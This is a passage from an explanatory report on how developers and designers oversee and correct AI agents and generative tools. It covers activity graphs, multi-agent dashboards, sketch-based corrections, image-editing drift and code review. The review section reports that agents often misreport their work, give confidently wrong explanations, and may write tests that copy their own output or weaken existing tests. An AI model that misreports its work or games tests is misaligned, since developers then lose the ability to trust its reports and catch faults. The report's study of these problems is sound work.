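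Chou and colleagues gave 16 developers the same coding agent, randomly assigning half to work with the graph and half with only the chat panel. The developers had 15 minutes for each of three tasks that built on one another in an open-source text-formatting library, then took a test on how the project worked.

The researchers compared the groups with Cliff's delta,

δ = P(*X* > *Y*) − P(*X* < *Y*)

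where *X* is the score of a randomly chosen person from the graph group and *Y* that of someone from the chat group. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that neither group tends to score higher.

| | Graph (median) | Chat only (median) | δ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the features they built, out of 16 | 6.0 | 5.5 | +0.03 (−0.49 to +0.53) |
| Understanding of how parts relate, out of 18 | 7.5 | 4.0 | +0.45 (−0.15 to +0.81) |
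| Finding exact places in the code, out of 5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | −0.45 (−0.80 to +0.12) |
| Extra minutes on later tasks compared with the first | 0.4 | 4.5 | −0.80 (−0.95 to −0.37) |

The graph made no clear difference to overall understanding. It may have helped people see how parts fit together and made them less aware of where the code was, but the intervals for both effects include zero. The result for pace is stronger. Everyone in the chat group slowed down on the later tasks, while the graph group mostly kept its speed. Chou and colleagues suggest that the graph helped people carry their understanding from one task to the next. With eight people in each group and many outcomes measured, the result needs repeating.

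People used the graph to follow the agent. In 12 of the 23 task periods in which someone used it, they first clicked on it while the agent was working. One participant felt most in control when the interface highlighted the part the agent was changing, but lost track during long stretches of autonomous work. Another couldn't inspect the graph while it rearranged itself after a change. Participants made 43 of their 47 requests to the agent through chat, and one participant made the other four through the graph.

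The study didn't measure whether people stopped mistakes sooner. Every participant passed every task's tests, so there may have been few serious mistakes to stop, and all eight people in the graph group admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them. People would also have trouble spotting the library mistake from the graph, because it mainly shows where the agent is working and much less about what it has decided. The box for the list would blink whether the agent was adding page numbers or infinite scroll.

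### Watching several agents

A developer who runs several agents at once has to decide which one to look at. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 58% of respondents rated tracking changes across files, sessions or agents as very or extremely demanding.

In August 2026, Codex gained a dashboard that lists all running sessions and lets the developer control them. *The codex agents Dashboard and codex queue* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the dashboard and a command that sends a message to any session from outside it. Before the dashboard, a developer had to search through a row of nearly identical terminal windows to find the right agent. Claude Code has a similar view. When a developer moves a session to the background there, its waiting messages move with it, so the agent still reads them in order.

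When several sessions are running, a correction can easily reach the wrong task. Codex's protocol guards against one version of this by requiring a steering request to name the turn it belongs to. The request fails if that turn is no longer active. In Kiro, a steering message that arrives just after the agent has finished becomes an ordinary prompt and starts new work. This is convenient if the message still makes sense, but an instruction like "skip the tests" could mean something quite different once the task is over.

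A dashboard is most useful for finding agents that have stopped. Codex marks sessions that are waiting for approval, so an interface can point them out to the developer. But a session building infinite scroll and a session building numbered pages are both marked "active", and the developer has to open the session to see which one the agent is building.

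## Correcting software by pointing and sketching

A developer who wanted page numbers but got infinite scroll can say so in one short sentence. Layout mistakes usually take more explaining. To get the agent to move one of three identical buttons slightly to the left, the developer has to describe which button, how far to move it, and what should stay in place, and the agent can misread any of these. If the developer can point at the button, they only need to describe the move.

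### What pointing adds to words

Marks work well for showing places, shapes and relations. A circle around a table shows a place on the page. A rough drawing of a bar chart shows a shape, and an arrow from some data to the drawing shows which data the chart should plot. Words are better for rules and for large groups of objects. It's easier to type "make all the red circles blue" than to click on each circle.

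*DirectGPT* (Masson, Malacria and colleagues, 2023) was an early system that let users point at what a prompt refers to. A user could select a word, a piece of code or a shape and type only the change, such as "synonym". They could also type "draw a black line from here to there", then drag one point from the drawing onto "here" and another onto "there".

When a user selected some text, the interface prompted the model to rewrite only that part, then inserted the new version itself. The model received the surrounding text for context but could not change it. In drawings, the interface gave every shape an identifier and used it in the prompt, so the user never had to describe the shape.

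Twelve people with programming experience used DirectGPT and a copy of ChatGPT, both running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, to edit short texts, simple drawings and JavaScript functions of about 15 lines.

| Average across all tasks | DirectGPT | Chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 56 s | 1 min 57 s |
| Prompts per task | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Words per prompt | 6 | 20 |
| Tasks that reached the three-minute limit | 8% | 35% |

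Pointing helped least with code. Participants finished the code tasks 27 seconds faster with DirectGPT, but rated their results only 0.10 points closer to the target on a five-point scale, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.66. They said code is easy to refer to in words, because a phrase like "the first inner for loop" is already precise. Pointing may be more useful on the page a program displays than on the code behind it.

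The tasks favored DirectGPT somewhat, since three of the four in each set called for changes to specific parts. The old model also made chat look worse, because it often removed a smiley's eyes too when participants asked it to remove the nose. A current model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but users would still have to spend time describing the nose.

### From a mark to a code change

A tool that accepts marks on a running page has to do roughly the following:

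1. Capture the page and the strokes drawn on it.
2. Work out which page element or lines of code the strokes refer to.
3. Have a multimodal model, which reads images as well as text, infer the change the person wants.
4. Have the model or a coding agent write the edit.
5. Show the result, so that the person can accept it, reject it or draw again.

A screenshot of a page doesn't record what happens when someone clicks. It also hides the containers that group the visible elements, as Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering*. Dense marks on a screenshot can cover the thing they refer to.

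A browser can report what lies under a given point, but a circle is harder to interpret because it usually takes in several nested elements, such as a link, the row of links around it and the panel around the row. Lists are also ambiguous because their code typically describes one item and repeats it, so a circle around the third item could refer to that item or to all of them.

Even when the tool finds the right elements, the mark can have several meanings. An arrow from a button to a panel could mean "move the button here" or "make the button open this". In *Code Shaping* (Yen, Zhao and Vogel, 2025), programmers who edited code by drawing on it used arrows to show the order of steps, to point out data the edit should use, and to mark the code that should change. Arrows are also ambiguous in animation, where one may mean "slide" or "rotate", so the system in *SketchDynamics* (Li, Wang and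 colleagues, 2026) asks the user about unclear sketches.

The model can also understand the mark and still write faulty code, so the last step, showing the result, has to reveal both kinds of mistake. A developer can best judge a button's position on the reloaded page, but only the diff shows whether the agent moved it by changing a component that twelve other pages share. If the result is wrong, the developer usually has to mark up a new screenshot, since the elements under the old marks may have moved.

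### Drawing on code

Yen and colleagues' editor runs on a tablet. In one example, a programmer circles a few lines of data, draws an arrow to a sketch of a bar chart, and draws another arrow back to the code with the word "def", which starts a function in Python. The model, GPT-4o, then writes a function that plots the data and inserts it at that spot.

The researchers developed the editor in three stages, each with a new group of six programmers. Every participant had about an hour for four Python tasks, such as extending a small class to handle a new type of data.

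In the first version, participants drew, pressed a button and waited for the code to change. They could rarely tell why the model had misread a sketch, and their median rating for the clarity of their sketches' effects was 3.5 out of 7. Two participants went back to the tablet's keyboard for small edits because typing was quicker than waiting for the model.

The second version displayed the model's interpretation beside each group of marks and showed the resulting edit as a diff. Participants still had to redo 23.2% of sketches because the model got them wrong. The researchers sorted 66 errors into six types. Most often, the new code didn't do what the participant wanted. The next most common errors were misreading the requested action and misrecognizing the writing or shapes. Participants could catch both in the displayed interpretation before any code changed. In the remaining errors, the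 model edited the wrong lines, wrote code that failed to run, or changed nothing.

Participants usually repaired a sketch by redrawing it with more detail, and much of that detail was text. One replaced the word "handle" with "def" to show that the code belonged in a new function. Another circled the name of a class so that the model would put the new code inside it. The editor had special brushes for commands such as "delete" and "replace", but five of the six participants didn't find them particularly useful. They preferred ordinary arrows and cross-outs.

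In the third version, an interpretation appeared soon after the participant stopped drawing. Symbols in the margin showed which lines the model would use and which it might change. One participant added an arrow and saw the target switch from the right code to the wrong code, in time to fix the sketch. After viewing the interpretation, participants went ahead with the edit 32.4% more often than in the second stage. That could mean the preview was better, but with six different people in each stage, the difference could also be due to chance.

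People also changed how they sketched to suit the model. One participant drew rectangles instead of circles because "the rectangle works better", and another gave up strikethroughs after some affected the wrong line. One of the fixed gestures, a cross, meant "reject this edit", and a participant accidentally triggered it by writing the letter "x".

All six participants in the last stage said they often redrew an edit that was already correct, because seeing it had given them a better idea. Counting redrawn sketches therefore overstates the model's errors, much as counting pushback in session logs does, since some pushback comes from users changing their minds.

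Yen and colleagues present drawing as an alternative to typing and don't claim it works better. They didn't compare the two, although five of the 18 participants said the spatial layout of sketches helped them convey an edit. The programs were also short (78 lines in one scenario), so the study can't show whether drawing works for a change that spans many files.

### Marks with fixed meanings

A tool can avoid most ambiguity by giving each mark one meaning. *Sketch Bug* (Chen and Vogel, 2026) applies this approach to a debugger, a tool that pauses a running program so that a programmer can inspect it. The system uses no AI. Any mark in the margin sets a breakpoint, a line where the program will pause. An L-shaped stroke advances the program by one step, and a triangle lets it run to the next breakpoint. If the programmer holds the pen still after a stroke and then draws a clockwise spiral,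 the command repeats for as long as the spiral continues.

Twenty-four programmers used both the pen and a mouse and keyboard to debug programs of 14 and 16 lines. They had to answer questions such as what a function returned on the 22nd pass through a loop.

| | Pen | Mouse and keyboard |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 23.8 | 60.1 |
| Time | 6.05 min | 5.20 min |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 72 | 82 |

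The difference in actions comes partly from how Chen and Vogel counted them. They counted a spiral that advances the program by 20 steps as one action, but 20 key presses as 20. The differences in time and usability weren't statistically significant. But the 95% interval for time runs from 0.34 minutes faster with the pen to 2.02 minutes slower, so the pen may well have slowed people down.

Fourteen participants liked the spiral for moving through a program smoothly. Twelve complained of imprecision, mostly because they overshot the step they wanted, and the prototype had no undo. Eleven mentioned that the system failed to recognize their drawings or that they had to divide their attention between the code and the drawing. Because each shape had a fixed meaning, participants didn't have to wonder how a model would interpret an arrow, but they had to remember the shapes and draw them accurately.

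Marks in the margin were among the more successful symbols because their position conveyed information. Most of the others worked like keyboard shortcuts but were harder to enter. Marks for correcting agents are probably also most useful when their position matters. A circle can show an agent which button to move, but drawing a square to stop a run has no obvious advantage over pressing Escape.

### How well models read drawings

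*FronTalk* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared written requests for web pages with drawn ones. It used 100 conversations about building a website, each with ten requests. A language model played the user and made each request either in text or through sketches and annotated screenshots. Another model then operated the finished sites to check them against 3,676 test cases.

Ten of the 12 models that could read images passed fewer tests when the requests came as drawings. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of them, fell from 75.0% to 68.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 45.5% to 59.3%, but this is weak evidence for drawing. It passed 77.5% when it received all the written requests at once, so its low score for text probably reflects trouble with long conversations.

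Wu and colleagues examined 608 test cases in which a model failed when given a drawing but succeeded when given the equivalent text. Most often, the model had copied the layout without making it work. In one case, it drew arrows for moving between pages, but clicking them did nothing. Models also overlooked written notes in crowded images.

Much of the gap came from poor drawings. GPT-4o, which played the user, expressed the intended request faithfully in 76% of checked cases when it drew, compared with 98% when it wrote. The researchers then had a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, make the drawings, which raised the figure to 95%, and tested three models again:

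| Tests passed | Text | Drawings by GPT-4o | Drawings by Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 23.7% | 16.1% | 20.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 43.8% | 30.4% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 54.1% | 39.1% | 53.1% |

With better drawings, Qwen3-VL did almost as well as with text, and the gap shrank by about half for the other two models. Real users may also leave things out when they draw, so a correction may fail because of the drawing rather than the model. All the models that received these requests date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may read drawings better. No real person took part as a user, so the results don't show whether drawing saves anyone time.

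Zhang and colleagues found the same split between appearance and function in their survey of 150 systems and benchmarks for turning pictures into software. In studies they cite, pages scored between 0.71 and 0.79 on a common measure of image similarity, but only 20% to 52% of their interactions worked. Models also tended to leave elements out of crowded pages. The model whose pages looked closest to the designs also wrote the least maintainable code, which a developer who checks only the page would not notice.

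Systems did better when they worked out how the parts of a page fit together before writing the code. The strongest ones also open the finished page, compare it with the picture and revise it. That comparison can show that a button is missing, but not whether a button works, which requires clicking it. A system called ReDemon-UI instead has the user demonstrate the intended behavior on a mock-up, then writes code to match.

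Zhang and colleagues warn that developers of these systems mostly report their own results on their own benchmarks, so the scores are hard to compare. The scores also mainly measure how well a system builds something from a picture. Correcting an existing application takes a different skill, because the agent has to change one part and leave everything else alone.

### Commercial tools

Several commercial and open-source tools accept pictures. Vercel's v0 builds an interface from a written prompt or an image. The open-source project screenshot-to-code converts a screenshot, or a frame from the design program Figma, into web code. Locofy, Anima, TeleportHQ and Builder.io's Visual Copilot convert design files. According to Zhang and colleagues, these tools emphasize code that developers can edit, but how the tools work is largely unpublished and there is no standard evaluation of them. It is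 therefore unknown how they compare with research systems.

Developers may not point even when a tool lets them. Participants in the Vibe-GUIDE study could request changes by clicking on the project map, but they nearly always typed in the chat. DirectGPT users, by contrast, used selection, dragging or earlier commands for 84% of their prompts. This may be because a box in Vibe-GUIDE stands for a whole feature, so clicking it narrows a request only slightly, while a selected word in DirectGPT identifies exactly what to change.

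To test a commercial tool fairly, researchers would give developers the same defects in a running application and randomly assign them to select, draw or type their corrections. They would record how long each developer took and how many attempts they made before accepting the result, along with any unwanted changes elsewhere.

### Circling the end of the list

Suppose the agent has built infinite scroll again, but the developer wants numbered pages. The developer could take a screenshot, circle the end of the list and draw boxes below it labelled 1, 2 and 3. Or they could type: "Replace the infinite scroll with numbered page links below the list, 20 items per page."

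| What the agent needs to know | Circle and boxes | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Which list to change | Clear | Clear if the page has only one list |
| Where the links go | Clear, including left, right or center | Below the list |
| What the links look like | Roughly clear | Missing |
| How many links to show | Three, or as many as the list needs | As many as the list needs |
| How many items fit on a page | Missing | 20 |
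| What to do with infinite scroll | Missing | Remove it |

An agent could also take the drawing too literally. The list keeps growing as the developer scrolls, so the circle may end up around item 60 of 800, and the agent could insert the page links after that item and leave the scrolling in place. It could build exactly three links for a list that needs 40 pages, or draw tidy boxes that do nothing, like the arrows in FronTalk.

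In this case the sentence is better. It's quick to type, and it includes the page size and the removal of infinite scroll, neither of which is easy to draw. The drawing becomes more useful if the page has two similar lists, or if the links have to fit in a narrow space beside a filter. The developer can then circle the spot and type the rest:

> Put numbered page links here, for this list only. Show 20 items per page and remove the infinite scroll. Clicking "3" should show items 41 to 60.

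The circle replaces a description of the list and the space beside the filter.

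## Correcting generated text, images and designs

People can't test an illustration or the tone of a letter the way a developer can test page links, by clicking "3" and looking for items 41 to 60. A picture can match everything in a request and still be wrong because the person who asked for it doesn't like it, even if somebody else would be happy with it. The person who asked has to judge each version and decide when to stop without a test.

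People's standards can also change as they work. *Exploration vs. Fixation* (2025) describes a tool that offers several ways to make a change to an image. Participants often chose something other than the default, and some said the options gave them new ideas. This suggests that people often start with only a partial idea of what they want.

### Correcting an animation in stages

Trinh, To and Le (2026), in *OmniScribble*, describe a system that animates drawings of several objects. Suppose a drawing shows a bird on a branch, and the user wants the bird to take off and the branch to sway. The AI has to decide which pen strokes belong to the bird and where the bird flies. If it went straight from drawing to video, the user would see neither decision until the end. OmniScribble shows each one separately:

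1. The user picks a drawing and a caption that describes the motion.
2. The AI groups the strokes into objects and colors each group on the drawing.
3. The system pauses. The user can accept the groups, edit them by hand, or ask the AI to revise them, with a written explanation if they like.
4. The AI draws a path for each object, with movable points along it, and the system pauses again with the same three choices.
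5. The system renders the animation from the final groups and paths.

If the AI groups a wing with the branch, the user can reassign the wing's stroke and keep the rest of the proposal. Correcting the grouping at step 3 also keeps the mistake out of the paths, much as correcting a coding agent's plan keeps a mistake out of the code.

Eight people aged 20 to 25, mostly university students, each made two animations with the AI's proposals and two by hand. Both methods used the same editing tools and renderer, and the researchers balanced the order of the methods and the choice of drawings.

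| Median | By hand | With AI proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Time until rendering starts | 233 s | 72 s |
| Workload, out of 100 | 15.1 | 5.2 |
| Sense of control, out of 7 | 5.5 | 6 |
| Match with the requested motion, out of 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 6 | 7 |

All eight participants were faster with the AI, even counting the time they spent on corrections, and the median saving was 71.4%. The differences in the last three rows are too small to mean much with eight people. The researchers assigned the captions, so participants were mostly judging the animation against someone else's description, which is a weak test of taste.

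Participants accepted 27 of the AI's 32 proposals immediately, including 15 of the 16 groupings. They repaired two proposals by hand and sent back three, all of which were paths. The AI made four revisions in response, and participants accepted only one unchanged. Correcting the paths raised the median time for that stage from 37 to 93 seconds, still less than the 158 seconds the stage took by hand.

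In interviews, participants said they edited by hand when the mistake was small, partly because a revision by the AI might spoil something they liked. They asked the AI for a revision when the whole motion was wrong in a way that was easy to describe, such as an object moving in the wrong direction. They also accepted some flawed proposals because a correction wasn't worth the wait, and some unexpected ones because they liked them better than their original idea. The high acceptance rate doesn't mean the proposals usually matched what people had in mind.

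Trinh and colleagues found that correcting AI proposals is faster than working by hand, but they didn't test a version that generates the whole animation in one go, so their results don't show whether the pauses help. They suggest letting users lock approved parts before asking for a revision, which OmniScribble can't yet do.

### Asking what a sketch means

In SketchDynamics, the animation system by Li and colleagues, the user draws a storyboard with whatever marks come to mind, and a model turns it into code that produces the animation. People don't share a notation for these storyboards. One participant had learned to draw arrows in an engineering class, and another said an arrow could show movement or just draw attention. Eight people tried the first version, which guessed what the marks meant, and judged five of their 24 animations to be failures.

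The second version asks about unclear marks before it generates anything. It has four kinds of question:

- If the model has a likely reading, it asks for a yes or no, for example on whether a line is a path for an object to follow.
- If a mark has several plausible readings, it shows animated previews to choose from. A curved arrow might mean that something rotates, or it might be part of the picture.
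- If the action is clear but an important number is missing, such as how long a ball takes to travel, it asks for the number.
- If a symbol is too rough to interpret, it asks for a note or an image file.

The model generates questions only about points that would noticeably change the result, and it saves the answers for later attempts. Eight new participants made 24 animations and received 87 questions, about 3.6 per animation. The most common type of question was a choice between previews. Participants rated 19 of the 24 results as closer to their intention than the first attempt. Two results, both involving bouncing or collisions, remained unsatisfactory. The drop from five failures to two could be chance, since the people and topics were different.

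Seven of these eight participants found the questions helpful, even though each one interrupted their work. This was probably because of the previews, which let a person watch two short animations and pick one without describing either.

Users only realized some of what they wanted after they saw the video. In the second version, a user who wanted to change one movement had to revise the storyboard and regenerate everything, and sometimes got a completely different animation. The third version lets the user pick a frame and draw or write on it, and the model then updates only the relevant code. Eight more people made 55 corrections this way. They drew 36 of them, usually to change a path, size or direction, and typed the rest, usually to change timing or repetition. In 10 of the 12 finished videos, users reported that the parts they hadn't corrected stayed the same. But the system couldn't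 handle "make this look more natural", which doesn't specify what to change or where. Complaints of this kind are common when people judge work by taste.

### Keeping the rest unchanged

Writers and designers can limit a correction to one part of the work in several ways. Tracked changes show each insertion and deletion in a document so the writer can accept or reject it. A mask marks the region of an image that the AI may change. Design files are made of layers, which stack objects on top of one another, and components, reusable parts such as buttons.

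| The person limits the correction to | What stays fixed | How unwanted changes get in |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked changes in a text | The old wording, until the person accepts the new | A broad rewrite leaves so many marks that the person accepts them all at once |
| A selected passage | Every word outside the selection | The new passage contradicts the rest, or uses a different name for the same thing |
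| A masked region of an image | The pixels outside the mask, if the tool copies them from the original | Some tools redraw the whole picture |
| One layer of a design | Objects on other layers | A moved object covers something on another layer |
| One component of a design | Everything that doesn't use the component | The change appears everywhere the component does, and a larger button can push its neighbors aside |

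A mask can also protect too much. If the AI removes a lamp inside the mask, the lamp's shadow may remain outside it.

Image editors are the least reliable at leaving the rest of the work unchanged. According to *Agent Banana* (2026), generative editors redraw regions they are supposed to leave alone, and those regions gradually take on the model's usual textures and style. Each version can look realistic, so the person may not notice. A designer in the study for *GenTune* (2025), a tool for refining images through their prompts, warned that clients often require complete consistency and may reject even minor structural changes.

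*Enhancing Generative AI Image Refinement with Scribbles and Annotations* (Park, George and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of telling an image model what to change. Thirty designers and design students used a typed prompt with a masked region, pen marks on the image, or both. Requests to turn an object averaged 16.9 seconds with the pen and 30.3 seconds with typing. The times didn't differ significantly for adding an object, changing its shape or adding a pattern.

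When participants could use both the pen and typing, 27 of 30 combined them to add a new object, drawing to show where it should go and typing to specify what it was. One preferred typing "golden retriever" to drawing one, because they thought the AI knew better than they did what the dog looks like. Participants rated the combination highest for refining an image over several rounds, at 6.2 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for the pen alone and 4.8 for typing alone. But Park and colleagues measured only how long people took to make each request and didn't score the resulting images, so the faster requests may not have produced better corrections.

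### What survives repeated editing

An edit that slightly damages the rest of a document may look fine, but the damage can build up over many edits. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this with pairs of edits that cancel out. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into one file per category, and then merges the files again. A perfect editor would end up with the original ledger. The score after *k* edits is

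RS@*k* = sim(*s*, *ŝ*)

where *s* is the original document, *ŝ* is the document after *k* edits, and sim measures how much of the content matches, from 0 to 1. The test covered documents from 52 fields, with a separate measure of similarity for each. In a recipe, for instance, it compares the ingredients, steps and tips. A smaller test applied the same method to images.

| Content preserved | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
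|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, text | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, text | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4, text | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image, images | 63.2% | 27.9% | 30.0% |

The three text models lost an average of 25% after 20 edits, but the losses were uneven. Most pairs of edits did little harm, and about 80% of the total damage came from pairs that lowered the score by at least 10 points. If GPT-5.4 had lost the same share each time, it would have preserved about 98.3% per edit, which most people would find hard to distinguish from perfect. The strongest models more often made content wrong than removed it, and a reader of a recipe, for example, would probably notice a missing ingredient sooner than an altered quantity.

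The test was deliberately harsh. Nobody checked the work between edits, each edit began in a new session, and in the main test the models rewrote the files in full. The four models that also tried basic tools for editing files and running code scored about 6 points lower on average with them than without them. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls the benchmark a stress test and says that commercial systems can reduce the damage by checking their work and using specialized tools. The models date from March 2026 or earlier, and they had been improving quickly. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o preserved only 14.7%.

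Image-editing models do better when they don't have to undo their own edits. In *MTEdit*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 sequences of eight different edits. An AI judge scored each result from 0 to 10 for how well it followed the latest instruction, and for how well it otherwise matched the original picture.

| | Match with the original, edit 1 | Edit 4 | Edit 8 | Following the instruction, edit 8 |
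|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 9.79 | 9.06 | 7.51 | 8.83 |
| GPT Image 2 | 8.72 | 7.82 | 5.81 | 7.11 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 9.60 | 7.69 | 4.52 | 6.38 |

Once either score fell below 6, the sequence counted as zero for all later edits. A low average may therefore combine many good pictures with some complete failures. Nano Banana Pro is the same model as Gemini 3 Pro Image, which preserved less than a third of the content after eight edits in the test by Laban and colleagues. The measured damage depends heavily on whether the model must restore the original picture or only produce one that still resembles it.

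Image quality fell much less for two of these models, so it gave little sign that their pictures matched the original less well. Nano Banana Pro's pictures scored 4.17 out of 5 for quality after the first edit and 4.05 after the eighth, and GPT Image 2's scored 4.22 and 4.17. Seedream 5.0 Lite's fell from 4.27 to 3.75, and Chen and colleagues saw visible flaws build up in most models' pictures. *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* (2026) describes a model without a safeguard for identity that carried out ten edits to a picture of a chef, but by the end the chef looked like a different person. *ACEdit* (2026) points out that earlier benchmarks made only three to five edits in a row, too few for this drift to build up. People correcting an image can miss the drift if they compare each version only with the previous one, so it helps to keep the original in view.

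### Whether people get closer to what they want

People can also discard a picture and write a new prompt. To test whether this works, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, showed people a picture that an image model had made and gave them five tries at prompting the same model to reproduce it. This meant that the model could produce the picture they wanted, and that other people could judge how close they came.

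The fifth picture was closer to the target than the first in only 62% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the improvement came just from having several tries. When a language model rewrote the first prompt without seeing the target or any of the pictures, its best result showed 52% of the improvement that people made with the same number of attempts.

Choosing between pictures worked better than rewriting prompts. In a second experiment with 500 people and an older image model, some participants wrote only the first prompt. In each later round they kept their current picture or picked one of two variants. Their last picture beat their first in 62% of cases when the variants were random, and in 74% when the researchers had trained the system to offer useful ones. For people who rewrote their prompts, it was 55%. Current models probably follow prompts more closely than the ones in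 these experiments. Participants were also copying a target, which is a different task from finding out what they like.

*Twin Co-Adaptive Dialogue for Progressive Image Generation* (2025) reports a study closer to ordinary use. Twenty people each refined images in 30 sessions with a system that asks clarifying questions. They felt best understood around the third round and most often finished in the fourth (21.1% of cases). People felt less understood in later rounds, but this may only be because those with easy requests had already finished.

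None of these studies had people make the same correction both by editing and by starting again, so we can only compare the two indirectly. Editing preserves more of what the person likes, at least for the first few rounds, but damage builds up with repeated edits. Starting again with a new prompt avoids that damage but may lose the parts that were right. A person could instead return to the original image and request all the corrections at once, which should avoid most of the damage if the model can follow a long request.

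### What carries over to software

OmniScribble's stages would suit many coding tasks. An agent could show the developer an editable page layout or database structure, and wait for approval before writing the code that depends on it. The participants fixed small mistakes by hand and described large ones in words, which also makes sense for code.

Gradual damage seems to be a much smaller problem in code. Python files lost less than 1% of their content on average over 20 edits in the stress test, and 17 of the 19 models preserved them almost perfectly. An agent can still change more than it needs to. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) measures this with a benchmark of 400 repair tasks. The researchers put one or two small faults into working code, such as "<" in place of "<=", so they know how small the right repair is.

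People can judge software at a glance, as they do images, but only the parts they can see. A user can tell immediately that an animated bird is flying the wrong way, and a developer can choose between five layouts for page links just as quickly. But five versions of the code behind those links might look identical on the screen and differ only when a reader changes a filter on page 3. More variants make it easier to choose a look, but variants that differ in behavior each need testing. Similarly, a reader can notice the wrong tone in the first paragraph of a text and still miss a wrong number on page 12.

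Limiting a correction to one part is also less reliable in software than in image editing. If an image editor copies back every pixel outside the mask, the rest of the picture is unchanged. In a program, an unchanged file can behave differently because the agent changed something it depends on. If the agent adjusts a shared pagination component to fix one list, every other list that uses the component changes too. A designer who edits a shared button has the same problem but can look over the other screens for anything out of place, while the developer may have to open each list and click through its pages.

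## Reviewing finished code

Once an agent reports that it has finished, a developer can check the work in several ways, such as clicking through every list. Some checks take seconds and others take an hour, so it makes sense to start with the quick ones. If a developer asked for numbered pages and the agent built infinite scroll, a quick look at the page can reveal the mistake before the developer reads 300 lines of code.

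### A review in six steps

Suppose the agent has built numbered pages, and reports that pagination works and all the tests pass. But the change breaks the browser's back button. A reader who clicks "3", opens item 47 and presses Back lands on page 1. A developer could review the change in this order:

1. Compare the result with the request. The developer rereads the original message, not the agent's summary of it, and opens the page. The links are there, with 20 items on each page. The request didn't mention the back button, so this step misses the fault.
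2. Check the scope. The agent changed the list component and the API, and added a test file. All of that is expected. An edit to the login code would need an explanation.
3. Read the diff. The agent keeps the page number in `useState(1)`, a variable inside the list component that starts at 1 again whenever the browser rebuilds the list. Someone who knows the framework may see the problem here. Anyone else would have to notice that no line puts the page number in the web address.
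4. Run the program. Clicking "3" shows items 41 to 60. If the developer then opens an item and goes back, as a reader would, the fault appears within seconds.
5. Try edge cases, such as the last page, an empty list, a filter chosen on page 3, a reload, and a link to page 3 sent to a colleague. The last two fail for the same reason as the back button.
6. Check the agent's report against evidence. The developer looks at the test output, makes sure the agent didn't delete or weaken any older tests, and reads the new ones.

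The new test loads the list component by itself, clicks "3" and checks that item 41 is at the top. It has no browser history, so it passes whether or not the back button works. The agent can fix the fault by putting the page number in the address, as in `?page=3`. It should also add a test that runs in a real browser, clicks "3", opens an item, goes back and checks that item 41 is at the top.

The sixth step is worth the time because agents often misreport their work, as the session logs showed.

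### Why agent code is hard to review

*Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) points out that review used to keep up with writing because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. Agents now write code faster than a senior engineer can read it. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that code per change at Meta grew by 105.9% in a year, and changes per developer by 51%. If both figures cover the same changes, each developer now submits about three times as much code (2.059 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). The share of changes that received a timely review fell.

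LeadDev, a publisher and events company for engineering leaders, surveyed 377 engineers and leaders in the US and Europe. Of these, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 67% said pull requests had grown (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and benefits if companies believe their reviewers can't keep up. Still, Meta's figures suggest that the problem is real.

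Mistakes in agent code also tend to look plausible. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) looked at patches (proposed code changes) that 39 agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports. Of the 14,446 patches that passed the benchmark's tests, 2,682 (18.6%) failed a stricter set of tests. Not all of those patches were wrong, because some of the stricter tests check details that the bug report didn't mention.

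A reviewer also can't question the author in the usual way. A colleague who kept the page number in memory may remember why. An agent will give a reason if asked, but in a new session it has only the code to work from, and even in the original session its reason may be wrong. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues estimated that the agent's explanations of its own actions were wrong 10% of the time, and said it always sounded confident. Another compared reading agent code to reading somebody else's handwriting. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that human reviewers across 300 open-source projects exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

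In the LeadDev survey, 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. In response to another question, 58% said they understood the intent of a change but not every detail. A reviewer with that level of understanding could easily miss the back button fault, because the intent of the change is correct.

### What passing tests prove

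Many of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One preferred reading test results because it was easier than going through the code. Another thought developers could stop reading agent code altogether, as long as people reviewed the tests and took full responsibility for them.

A test only covers the cases its author thought of, so its value as evidence depends on who wrote it and what they based it on. Tests that existed before the change, and that the agent hasn't edited, are good evidence that old features still work. A test that a person wrote from the request, before seeing the code, is good evidence that the new feature does what they wanted.

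Tests written by the agent that wrote the code are weaker evidence, because any misunderstanding in the code is likely to be in the tests as well. If the agent forgot the back button when writing the code, it will probably forget to test it too. It may even run its code and copy the output into a test as the expected answer, so that the test passes even if the output is wrong.

A developer can check whether tests catch faults by deliberately adding one to the code. If the developer changes the page size from 20 to 21 and every test still passes, the tests don't check page size. This method doesn't reveal missing tests, such as one for the back button. To find those, the developer can list the behavior they expect before opening the test file, then look for anything the tests don't cover.

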